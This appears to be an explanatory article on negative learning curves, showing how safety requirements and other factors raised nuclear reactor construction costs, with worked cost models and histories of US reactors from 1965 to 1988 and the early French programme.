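# Negative learning curves in safety engineering: when safety requirements raise costs faster than experience lowers them

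## Learning curves and how they can turn upward

A learning curve shows how the cost of one unit of a product changes with the total number made so far. In most industries it slopes downward. *The curse of rising costs* (2015), a chapter on the economics of nuclear power, gives wind power as a typical case, in which each doubling of installed capacity lowers the cost of a kilowatt-hour by about 10%. The curve for nuclear reactors has sloped upward, and a kilowatt of capacity costs more to build in the most recent reactors than it did in the first ones, even after adjusting for inflation.

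*Negative learning* is a rise in real (inflation-adjusted) unit cost as cumulative output grows, whatever the cause. The term can be misleading, because the builders may still be learning a great deal. One explanation for the rise is that they learn both how to make the product more cheaply and how it can fail. Each newly discovered way of failing may require another barrier, test or inspection. If this extra work raises costs faster than experience lowers them, each unit costs more than the one before.

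### Wright's airplanes

The American aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published what is probably the earliest study of learning curves, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", in 1936. Colasuonno's 1967 US Air Force thesis on the early literature, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports that Wright had been studying the question since 1922. Wright measured labour as the average direct labour hours per airplane over all the airplanes built so far. Each time the number built doubled, that average fell by the same proportion, which *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) puts at 20%. Raw materials got cheaper much more slowly. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) gives Wright's result for them as a "95% curve", meaning a 5% fall per doubling.

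The usual formula is

C = C₁ × x^(−b)

where C is the cost of a unit, C₁ the cost of the first unit, x the number of units made so far, and b a number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x always multiplies C by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it. A 20% rate corresponds to b ≈ 0.32 and produces these costs:

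| Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit (first unit = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 16 | 41 |
| 32 | 33 |
| 64 | 26 |

The savings come early because the first doubling takes one extra unit and the last one in the table takes 32. *The curse of rising costs* gives the example of folding a paper hen, which takes a beginner more than ten minutes, but barely a minute after a thousand or so hens. A thousand is about ten doublings, so going from ten minutes to one means the time falls by roughly 21% per doubling, close to Wright's rate for airplanes.

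J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War aircraft data, plotted the hours for each successive airplane instead of the running average. On logarithmic axes the two lines run parallel after the first few units, and at a 20% learning rate the latest airplane takes about 68% of the average hours. The choice matters more when costs are rising, because a running average includes the cheap early units and so understates the cost of the newest one.

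Cost analysts still rely on these curves, which Ahern and Ritschel (2025) describe as routine tools in defence budgeting. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's formula to project the cost of an *nth-of-a-kind* fusion plant (a later unit, built after experience with the design) from that of a *first-of-a-kind* plant (the first unit built to it). The forecasts are rough, though. Colasuonno reports a study by Armen Alchian of the RAND Corporation, who found that an industry-average curve was off by about 25% in predicting the labour needed for the first thousand aircraft. A curve fitted to one manufacturer's own record was still off by 22%. Rates also vary with the type of work. In a 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch, machining improved by about 13% per doubling and assembly by about 25%.

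Wright assumed that nobody makes major changes to the product during production, but new safety rules often force such changes to reactors.

### Where the argument comes from

At first some engineers expected reactor costs to fall with experience, as airplane costs had. In *Application of the Learning Curve Technique to Nuclear Power Production*, a master's thesis from the late 1960s, O'Connor concluded that reactor costs were falling steadily enough to forecast from cumulative capacity and plant size alone. But most of the plants in the data were still being designed or built, so the falling costs were largely estimates, and O'Connor acknowledged that such estimates had tended to rise over time.

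According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a Harvard–MIT team led by I. C. Bupp found in 1974–75 that the capital costs of nuclear plants had risen two to three times faster than those of coal plants since the late 1960s. William Mooz of RAND then showed that real reactor costs kept rising just as sharply in the second half of the 1970s.

By June 1979, the nuclear engineer B. I. Spinrad saw "some signs" that the exponent b had been negative for some periods, even after adjusting for inflation in construction (*Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*, 1980). Spinrad suggested that political pressure from opponents had stifled innovation by making regulators and industry reluctant to change anything, but still expected a small positive b over the long run. This mechanism differs from one in which experience reveals hazards, although the two would look much the same on a chart.

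The hazard argument has no single founder. According to Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Lovins (1986) discussed a broader theory in *Origins of the Nuclear Power Fiasco* under the name "Bupp-Derian-Komanoff-Taylor hypothesis", after earlier writers. Grubler summarises the theory as saying that the more people use a technology, the more complex it inevitably becomes, and that this complexity limits or reverses the savings from learning. His examples from nuclear power are managing the whole fuel cycle, running reactors up and down to follow demand, and tightening safety standards as operating experience reveals unanticipated problems.

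Safety is therefore only one part of the complexity theory. Grubler did not think it was an important part in France, where reactor costs per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold, and attributed the rise mainly to larger reactors and a new national design. The journal version of the study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010), is subtitled "A case of negative learning by doing", and a reader who knows only the subtitle could easily take it as evidence about safety rules.

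*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) lists five studies, from Komanoff (1981) to Cooper (2012), which argue that vendors used their experience to design bigger and more complicated reactors that took longer to build and needed closer monitoring by regulators. On that account, safety oversight is partly a consequence of reactor size. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, objects in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the claim of inherent negative learning rests on evidence from two countries over two decades.

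### Work, and the cost of work

The narrower argument about safety depends on distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. *Production knowledge* is what builders learn about making the same thing with less labour, material and time. *Safety knowledge* is what people learn about how a system can fail and how to prevent it. Safety knowledge adds to the cost of a unit once that knowledge becomes a *safety requirement*. A safety requirement is a rule, set by a regulator or the maker, that a design, test, record or procedure must satisfy for safety reasons.

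A two-factor model puts the argument in exact form:

unit cost = amount of work required × cost of each piece of work

Unit cost can rise with experience because safety requirements add work even as production knowledge lowers the cost of each piece of work. Suppose that each time output doubles, production knowledge cuts the cost of a piece of work by 20%, while new safety requirements increase the amount of work by 40%. Unit cost then rises by 12%, since 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12.

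In an invented example, the first unit takes 100 pieces of work at $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. The second takes 140 pieces at $0.8 million each, or $112 million. By the eighth unit, after three doublings of the number built, each piece costs $0.51 million, about half the original cost. But the unit now takes 274 pieces, so it costs about $140 million, 40% more than the first.

In general, let the work grow as x^s and the cost of each piece fall as x^(−b). Multiplying the two gives

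C = C₁ × x^(s − b)

and the direction of the curve depends only on which exponent is larger. If b exceeds s, cost falls. If s exceeds b, it rises, and the learning rate drops below zero. In the example s is about 0.49 and b about 0.32, so the learning rate is −12%. (Negative rates take some getting used to. The −115% that Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated for US reactors means that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.) The break-even point is not where one might guess. To cancel a 20% saving, the added work has to reach 25% per doubling, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

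With fixed exponents, this curve either always falls or always rises. It can change direction if safety work is a separate cost added to the rest. Suppose the first unit costs 100, of which 90 is ordinary construction that gets 20% cheaper per doubling and 10 is safety work that grows by 40%. The total falls to 86, 77 and then 74 over the first three doublings. It then rises to 75 at the sixteenth unit and 83 at the thirty-second, as safety work becomes the larger part of the cost. Aircraft analysts encountered the same arithmetic decades ago. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined whether airframe costs follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. One argument against this, as Colasuonno recounts, was that the total can be straight only if all its component curves have the same slope.

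The model cannot show why costs changed, because it fits any series of costs. For any cost and any amount of work, some price per piece makes the multiplication come out right. A 12% rise in cost could come from 40% more work at a 20% lower price per piece, or from a less productive workforce doing the same work with no new safety requirement. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate evidence on quantities of material, hours worked and the reasons for design changes. Spinrad warned against "facile causal explanations" of fitted curves. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes a similar mistake with falling costs, in which an analyst who fits cost to output alone credits experience on the job with savings that came from research.

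### From requirements to complexity

A *safeguard* is any device, filter, test or procedure added to prevent or limit harm. Adding one safeguard can create a need for others. For example, a second cooling pump protects against the failure of the first, but if the power cables of both run through one room, a single fire can stop both pumps. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several supposedly independent safety devices at once. To prevent this, they may ask for a separate cable route, a separate room and a fire barrier in between.

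A safety requirement can raise *direct costs*, which pay for the physical plant, or *indirect costs*, which pay for engineering, supervision, inspection and other support. Much of the added work is indirect, such as writing and checking the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A requirement can be especially expensive when it comes as a *retrofit* (*backfit* in US nuclear regulation), a required change to something already built or under construction, because workers may have to take down a wall they have built and build it again.

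*Complexity* is the number of parts, controls, checks and procedures in a system and of the connections among them. Researchers rarely count all of these. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that studies usually treat more components, new control systems, duplicated equipment and added safety features as signs of complexity. Connections can grow faster than parts. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Spinrad expected complexity to grow faster than plant size beyond some point.

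Complexity and cost can rise separately. Raising wages or rebuilding a wall makes a plant more expensive but no more complex, while an extra check in control software may add many connections for little money. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the EPR, a recent European reactor design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and uses about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. The containment structures and cooling systems add complexity, while the extra steel and cement mostly add quantity. Complexity has to be judged separately from cost, because it would be circular to infer that a reactor is complex from its high price and then use complexity to explain the price.

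### Reading an upward curve

Even an accurate learning curve is easy to misread, because its horizontal axis shows cumulative output, while safety knowledge may grow with something else, such as calendar time or accidents. *Can America Build Nuclear Again Part 1*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a comparison by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016). Reactors that were under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and finished afterwards had median costs 2.8 times those of plants completed before it. If the accident caused that increase, the number of reactors already built had little to do with it. But Koomey points out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that costs were already rising rapidly before 1979, so the accident cannot be the full explanation either.

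The effects of time and output are hard to separate even without accidents. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Sahal (1979) with noticing that if output grows exponentially and cost changes exponentially over the same years, the two fit Wright's formula even if they are unrelated. Suppose regulators tighten the rules at a steady pace that adds 12% to unit cost every three years. While output doubles every three years, the learning rate is −12%. If orders then slow, so that output takes ten years to double, the rate becomes −46%, even though neither the builders nor the regulators have changed what they do. Statistical studies of US reactors have had this problem when trying to measure regulation. CERNA, a research centre at the Paris school of mines, has compared some of these studies. Some use a simple time trend, which also picks up everything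 else that changed over the years. Others count the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which measures regulation more directly.

Spinrad thought a firm's costs should depend mainly on its own output and partly on the whole industry's. Safety requirements can spread faster than skill, because a regulator can apply the lesson of one plant's failure to every other plant. A company that builds its first reactor late in the industry's development may therefore have to meet all the accumulated requirements with little of the production knowledge that other firms have gained.

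Another difficulty is treating all the units as the same product. A reactor with more safeguards is safer if they work, so comparing its price with that of an early reactor is a bit like comparing the price of a car that has airbags with that of one that has none. In the worked example above, the builders could make the original design for $51 million by the eighth unit, but the unit they actually build costs about $140 million. Cost at constant safety has fallen by half while the price has risen by 40%, and that rise still counts as negative learning under the definition. Because nobody builds the original design any more, an analyst has to estimate the $51 million.

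Asher had the same worry about airplanes. Colasuonno quotes the remark that two models "rarely experience the same number of changes", which makes their curves hard to compare. The best alternative is to compare near-identical units. Escobar Rangel and Leveque did this for French reactors and found that moving to larger reactors raised costs, while repeating the same reactor lowered them. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found savings only where the same firm managed the construction of the same reactor model again. They also found that innovation was associated with higher costs, which they attribute to its focus on safety. Neither result shows whether the extra safety was worth its cost, which would take evidence on accidents and risk as well.

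Finally, most studies of reactors use *overnight cost*, the construction cost without interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Changes in interest rates do not distort this measure, so AEI can attribute the 2.8-fold difference to physical rework and redesign rather than financing. But delay is one of the main ways a safety requirement can raise costs, and overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up in the meantime. At 7% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly over construction, costs about $5.9 billion by the day it opens if construction takes five years and about $7.1 billion if it takes ten.

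Mixing the two measures is worse than using either one alone. O'Connor's figures from the 1960s include interest during construction, but overnight costs for later reactors do not. Putting them on one chart would make the early plants look too expensive and the later rise in costs look too small.

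## American reactors, 1965 to 1988: how safety findings became construction costs

A typical American reactor that opened in 1971 had an overnight cost of about $430 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars. By 1978 the cost was $1,020, and for reactors due to open between 1983 and 1987 the median was $1,725 (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1984, *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*). The first two figures are based on the costs of finished plants, which the energy analyst Charles Komanoff collected for his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, and the third on the utilities' own estimates. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, put the average rise in real capital costs since the early 1970s at 14% a year, or about sixfold in all. This increase is larger in part because his capital costs include financing, which overnight costs exclude.

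Coal plants, which needed the same welders, steel and concrete, shared some of the rise in costs. Komanoff found that a nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. If a reactor's real cost grew about 2.4-fold in those years, a coal plant's grew by about two-thirds, partly because of new pollution controls such as scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. The increase specific to reactors was therefore about 43%.

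Rising construction costs changed how utilities chose between reactors and coal plants. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20 to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price. By 1978 the difference had passed that limit, and reactors built in the 1980s cost on average between 2.0 and 2.5 times as much to build as coal plants.

### Earthquakes, tornadoes, pipes and cables

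In the early 1960s Pacific Gas and Electric proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Until then, designers of nuclear plants had not considered earthquakes, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The company gave up the site in 1964. Later analysis showed that severe earthquakes were possible in many more places than previously thought, and even plants far from California had to be protected against them.

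By the late 1970s the requirements covered the plant's pipes. Simple metal supports may not hold a pipe in an earthquake, but clamping it in place would strain its welds as it heated up and lengthened. Engineers turned to *snubbers*, shock absorbers that let a pipe move slowly but lock when it moves suddenly. A simple support cost several hundred dollars and a snubber many thousands, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Snubbers also need inspection and testing, because they can seize up and strain the pipes they should protect. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 critique, warned more generally that safety systems can interfere with one another and may themselves threaten the reactor.

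Tornado rules had a similar origin. Regulators had none until a utility applied to build in a tornado-prone region, and the review showed that the danger was much more widespread than they had assumed. They then applied the lesson to other plants.

Reactor makers found some of the hazards themselves. General Electric and Westinghouse discovered that large forces could act on the containment structure and on the supports of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Komanoff's book lists this among the problems found in reviews of new plants. Mark Cooper of Vermont Law School, a critic of nuclear power, quotes the passage in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*.

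Burst pipes were a related worry. When a high-pressure pipe breaks, the escaping jet can whip the loose end around and smash nearby equipment, possibly including the backup pump meant to deal with the leak. During the 1970s builders added restraints to hold the pipes and barriers to stop flying fragments. They also moved main and backup equipment farther apart, which takes more space and longer cables. This separation is probably one reason a plant planned in 1971 needed about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt, while plants under construction in the early 1980s averaged about 5,000.

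The cables also proved to be a hazard. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some cables where they passed through a wall. The fire spread along the cables and caused a common-cause failure, disabling much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment because wires for supposedly separate systems ran close together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two months earlier, responded with new rules on fireproof construction and ventilation, which Komanoff called costly. Wrapping a cable to protect it from fire also makes it shed its own heat less easily, which reduces the current it can carry, so the designer may have to choose a thicker cable.

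Findings like these went into *regulatory guides*, documents describing designs and methods that the regulator would accept. Komanoff counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Cooper starts from 3 in 1970, and the engineer Nick Touran (2020) counts 4 guides and positions in 1970 and 304 in 1978. The series had just begun, so its growth rate depends mainly on the starting year. The count is also crude, because a guide about one type of valve counts as much as one about earthquakes. By Touran's count, engineering standards for nuclear equipment grew from 400 to 1,800 between 1970 and 1978. Professional societies wrote many of these standards, often anticipating the regulator.

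The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, estimated that over the 1970s these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design engineering. IFP also cites a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, that quantities of material had generally grown by only 25 to 50% since the early 1970s. If Oak Ridge was closer to the truth, the extra concrete and steel cannot explain why costs more than doubled, and most of the increase must have paid for people's time.

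### More reactors, less risk for each

New hazards explain why regulators had to ask for more just to get the level of safety they thought they already had. Komanoff's book also gives a reason for raising the level itself. It depends on simple multiplication:

expected accidents per year = number of reactors × chance of an accident per reactor per year

If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, ten reactors would have one accident every thousand years on average, and a hundred would have one every century. For a hundred reactors to average only one accident every thousand years, the annual chance for each would have to fall to 1 in 100,000.

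In the 1960s, regulators already thought that reactors should be made safer as their number grew. In 1965 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wrote that stricter design standards would become desirable as reactors became larger and more numerous and moved closer to cities. A 1967 AEC report argued for reducing the already small probability of an accident because utilities were planning so many plants. In 1973 the AEC's staff applied the same reasoning to the risk that a reactor's automatic shutdown would fail when the reactor needed to shut down at once. They considered this risk acceptable with the few plants then running, but thought design improvements would be appropriate as more opened.

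On this argument, safety requirements grow with output itself, whereas many other explanations tie them to accidents or to the passing of time. If regulators want to hold the total risk steady, the chance of an accident per reactor has to halve each time the fleet doubles. If each halving takes more than 25% extra work, the break-even point for a 20% saving, each reactor costs more than the last. (The fleet in operation is not quite the same as cumulative output, but in the 1970s few reactors had retired.)

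The argument has a gap, though. A $10 million device that prevents the same expected harm at each reactor is as good a buy for the hundredth reactor as for the first. The size of the fleet matters only if the reactors are linked, for instance because one accident could turn the public against all of them, or because one expensive piece of design work could serve a hundred plants instead of ten.

I. C. Bupp, who had led the Harvard–MIT study of reactor costs, wrote the foreword to Komanoff's book. Cooper quotes Bupp calling Komanoff's argument "an important and challenging hypothesis" while still preferring to blame a breakdown of the democratic political process. In a 1978 book with Jean-Claude Derian, Bupp had blamed much of the trouble on haste. Reactor makers sold large plants without waiting for the results of long experiments and prototypes, because they expected learning to lower costs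 and make up for their losses on the first plants. This explanation fits well with Komanoff's, since faults that a prototype would have revealed are likely to be discovered in a customer's plant instead.

Komanoff expected new requirements to keep coming even if reactor orders slumped. The number of safety problems found per reactor would eventually fall, but the number found each year could keep rising for a while because more reactors would be running.

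### Nuclear-grade concrete and steel

Many safety requirements added work without changing the physical plant. *Quality assurance* means testing parts and keeping records to show that each one matches the design. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, it applied even to small adjustments. When two components interfere with each other on an ordinary site, workers move one. At Diablo Canyon they had to document the clash, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. Meanwhile the crew set up at another job and later came back. Records for every safety-related circuit listed the type of wire, the reel it came from, its factory test and the names of its installers.

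Structural supports for nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for general construction, which nuclear builders could also use until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed almost all of the difference to quality control. A later estimate (Dawson, 2017), reported by IFP, is lower. It attributes 41% of the cost of structural steel in a nuclear plant and 23% of the cost of concrete to quality control, which would make the steel about 1.7 times as expensive as it would be without the extra checks, and the concrete about 1.3 times.

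The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, found some nuclear-grade parts that cost 50 times as much as standard industrial ones, partly because many manufacturers decline to deal with the paperwork, so fewer compete. An engineer who had made both ordinary and nuclear pressure vessels recalled that the design work was essentially the same, but that the nuclear vessels required a great deal of paperwork.

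Early reactors had given regulators good reason to require this paperwork. Cooper reproduces a list of faults they had found before 1979, including safety systems whose wiring still did not match the design after extensive testing, and vital components made of poor materials. Keeping a file on every circuit addressed the wiring problem directly, but it is unclear whether solving the problem required that many records.

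### Finished work, done again

Many requirements arrived as retrofits, after construction had started. IFP gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. Moving the hole on a drawing costs almost nothing. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut into it and reinforce it, or engineers may have to reroute the pipe, which then runs into something else. A nuclear site could have up to 5,000 construction workers, and many of them might be waiting for a decision.

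A 1980 survey asked craft workers at nuclear sites how they spent their time. In an average week they lost 11 hours because materials or tools were unavailable, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Together these losses took nearly 25 hours, or 62% of a 40-hour week. With other losses included, close to 75% of their time was lost or used unproductively. Missing tools are a failure of management, whatever the rules are. Only the 5.75 hours were clearly rework, and some of that corrected ordinary mistakes. Workers also said that they had to remove and reinstall work because inspectors interpreted the same plans and codes differently.

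The survey matters for the two-factor model because hours worked are the usual measure of how much work a plant requires. In estimates that the Office of Technology Assessment collected, craft labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due to open in 1982–85. Engineering and other non-manual work rose from 1.3 hours in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the work grew more than sixfold. But if workers lost most of their week, many of those hours were waiting time, and the work that the rules required grew by much less. The hours alone don't show how much of the growth was required work and how much was waiting, because a plant with more requirements is also harder to organise.

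Changing rules affected the contracts too. In the mid-1960s manufacturers had sold some reactors at a fixed price. Later builders usually worked on cost-plus contracts, under which the utility pays whatever the job costs plus a fee, so the builder has little reason to finish cheaply. In *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, Devanney blames the regulator for the change, since no builder could safely promise a price while the AEC could change the rules after the signing. That explanation is good but probably incomplete, because General Electric had built some of its early plants as loss-leaders and could hardly have kept doing so. Those low early prices also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

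Construction times lengthened as well. Plants that received construction permits between 1966 and 1971 took 60 to 80 months to complete, with the later ones taking longer. Those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months. Coal plants took about 60 months throughout. Some of the extra time had causes other than safety. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal court required the AEC to review each plant's environmental effects, which lengthened the process. Growth in electricity demand also fell from about 7% a year before 1973 to 2.6% afterwards, and some utilities slowed construction of plants they no longer needed so soon.

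### Estimates that assumed the rules would stand still

Forecasters repeatedly and wrongly expected costs to stabilize. The National Regulatory Research Institute (NRRI 1980), which does research for state utility regulators, reported that Long Island's Shoreham plant would cost at least five times its first estimate. In a 1982 analysis of 75 American plants, final costs were two to four times the initial estimates.

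United Engineers & Constructors, a Philadelphia firm, prepared the federal government's cost forecasts. Its engineers drew up a conceptual plant that met an assumed set of safety and environmental requirements. They estimated the labour, materials and equipment it would need and multiplied these by current wages and prices. Then they added a contingency allowance, typically 10 to 15%, for strikes, late deliveries, new safety rules and other problems. The method works well for a coal plant, whose design hardly changes during construction.

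An allowance meant to cover cost increases over a whole project could not work for reactors whose real cost was rising by 14% a year. Komanoff pointed out that a single year of such growth used up the allowance. Over eight years, growth at that rate multiplies the cost by 2.9. In 1977 the Department of Energy estimated that a reactor finished in 1986 would cost $1.1 billion per thousand megawatts. This turned out to be half the actual cost, even after Komanoff adjusted for unexpected inflation and interest rates.

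In 1976 the head of cost estimation at United Engineers warned New York's utility regulators that the firm's figures assumed no changes in the rules after the end of 1975. The firm's reports for the federal government contained no such warning. A 1977 Ford Foundation report by independent experts relied on industry and government estimates of nuclear costs, and the estimators then cited the report as confirmation.

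Other forecasters mixed estimated costs with actual ones. In 1978 Lewis Perl, a consultant to the utilities, fitted cost trends to plants that had opened by 1977, and every version showed costs rising sharply. When Perl added the utilities' estimates for unfinished plants, the trend became unclear. Mixing the two kinds of data also weakened O'Connor's thesis from the 1960s.

Komanoff extended the cost trend from completed plants. His 1981 book predicted that reactors finished in the mid-to-late 1980s would cost 1.75 to 2.65 times as much as coal plants, which proved about right. He blamed both safety rules and bad management for the trend, but the forecast's accuracy does not show that he was right about the causes, because extending the trend would have worked whichever one was responsible.

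### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down as it should, but a pressure relief valve opened and then failed to close, and a control room light led the operators to believe it had. They also misread other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. Engineers had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, but this one came after relatively few years of reactor operation.

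The NRC ordered plants across the industry to install instruments showing whether such valves were actually open and whether water still covered the fuel. Plants also had to improve their control rooms and operator training, and prepare emergency plans. According to Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, the burden of proof before the accident had been on regulators, who could impose only requirements that kept nuclear power commercially viable. After the accident, Chairman Joseph Hendrie told the industry that safety had to be the dominant consideration.

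IFP cites an estimate that the new requirements added about 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of its materials. These increases seem too small to explain the 2.8-fold gap in median cost between reactors finished before the accident and those still under construction when it happened. The later group also took 2.2 times as long to build, according to AEI.

Three Mile Island probably caused less than half of the gap in cost. At 14% a year, costs would have risen 2.8-fold in about eight years without the accident, and most of the later group opened about a decade after most of the earlier one. The comparison is also slightly biased, because plants running late for other reasons were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. To avoid this bias, the Office of Technology Assessment preferred to group plants by the date construction started.

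The accident could still have added more to the cost of a half-built plant than the 10 to 15% for a new one, because changes are harder to fit into a plant already under construction. But Touran's figures for retrofits suggest a smaller effect. Retrofits added about 28% to capital costs on average, and only 12% of that increase, or about 3% of the cost of a plant, was related to Three Mile Island. Half came from other regulation, and the remaining 38% paid for improvements that the utilities had chosen themselves.

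The plants caught in mid-construction also varied enormously. Of the 51 reactors completed after the accident, 38 cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt and 10 cost between $6,000 and $11,000, according to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out. (Speed was no guarantee of a low price, though. River Bend in Louisiana also went up faster than average, and Komanoff found its real cost per kilowatt to be the fourth highest in the industry.)

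### Same regulator, different costs

All these companies answered to the same federal regulator, yet in the plans for the 1980s the most expensive plant, Shoreham, cost over four times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest, Duke Power's McGuire. Sites in the Northeast had higher wages and shorter building seasons, and companies that had built reactors before tended to build them at lower cost. Rules that applied everywhere cannot alone explain a fourfold spread, but they could have contributed to it if experienced builders handled changes much better than novices did.

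Pairs of similar plants give a better idea of what the rules themselves cost. Florida Power & Light meant the second St. Lucie reactor to be identical to the first except for regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management. It opened seven years later and cost about 50% more in real terms. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors in Illinois to cost about 90% more than the similar pair at Zion, which it had finished eleven years earlier. Both increases come to about 6% a year, while the typical plant's overnight cost rose by about 10% a year between 1971 and the mid-1980s. So even capable builders repeating their own designs faced rising costs, which fits the safety explanation, but they kept the rise well below the average. The true cost of the new rules may have been a bit more than 6% a year, because the builders' experience should have been pulling the other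 way. (Eash-Gates and colleagues later found the same direction in a larger sample, with later plants of a design costing more than the first.)

Komanoff has since put more weight on management. Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, describes a forecast in which he and James Boucher blame the high cost of the recent Vogtle reactors in Georgia on their owner's incompetence and expect new American reactors to cost about half as much. He had told an anti-nuclear rally in Washington in May 1979 that nuclear power was finished, but by September 2026 he supported building new reactors.

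In the 1970s and 1980s, the industry mostly blamed regulation for rising costs. Utilities complained of a ratchet, in which each requirement became the starting point for the next and regulators rarely removed one. Government officials instead blamed the industry's poor labour productivity, faulty equipment and bad management. The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* reported in 1981 that the Atomic Industrial Forum conceded that Komanoff's new book described the industry's problems well, but expected costs to level off. A utility spokesman called the 1970s an exceptional decade of regulatory change.

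Doan Phung, in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power*, accused critics of ignoring rising costs in the rest of the economy. This objection is fair for figures in current dollars, but Komanoff adjusted his figures for inflation and compared reactors with coal plants.

The record of the early reactors is the best evidence against the charge of needless ratcheting, because it gave regulators good reason not to loosen the rules. They had set standards they thought were cautious, and expected to relax some of them once operating experience proved favourable. Instead they learned of plants that had lost normal and emergency power in the same incident, control rods that stuck, operators who disabled shutdown systems, and fuel that partly melted. Later, a single fire disabled systems that were supposed to be separate.

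A real hazard does not justify every rule written in response to it. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* accepts that some of the regulations came from experience, but says nobody knows whether the growth in their number and strictness was worth its cost. Regulators at the time could not have known either, because they could not reliably measure how much a single part or procedure added to a plant's safety. The 1987 Cato critique argued that regulators had a political reason to write detailed rules in these conditions, since a regulator who cannot prove that a plant is safe can at least point to a list of requirements. Until the mid-1980s, the NRC did not insist that most retrofits improve safety substantially and by enough to justify their cost.

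## France, South Korea, China and the dispute over a general rule, 1974 to 2026

France built its reactors under more favorable conditions than American utilities had. One state-owned company, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered all of them in series of similar units and managed the construction itself. The safety regulators belonged to the government or answered to the atomic energy commission, the CEA, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently. The 58 reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in the United States. If American costs rose only because regulators kept changing the rules and every utility ordered a different design, French costs should have stayed level or fallen.

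For most of the French nuclear programme, outsiders could not check construction costs. In 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin commissioned a study of the industry's economics, and its appendices gave EDF's construction spending for each year but not for each reactor. Grubler therefore had to estimate reactor costs from the yearly figures.

### Costs inferred from yearly spending

Grubler took each reactor's construction start and end dates from an international database. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls, much as it had at two plants whose records he found. This let him estimate how much of each reactor EDF had built in a given year. He added up these amounts in megawatts and divided the year's spending by the total. For example, if EDF spent 3 billion francs in a year and completed one-fifth of each of three 1,000-megawatt reactors,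 it built the equivalent of 600 megawatts, at 5,000 francs per kilowatt.

In 1998 francs, the cost per kilowatt was about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the last series of four reactors it was about 14,500, roughly 3.5 times the 1974 figure. Grubler tried 24 combinations of spending data, construction dates and spending patterns, and the cost rose 3-fold to 4.2-fold in all of them.

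The spending data include interest during construction, so these are not overnight costs. The interest makes the rise look somewhat steeper because the later reactors took longer to build. But even at 7% interest, lengthening construction from 63 months (the average for the first series) to 126 months (the average for the last) adds only about 20% to the final cost.

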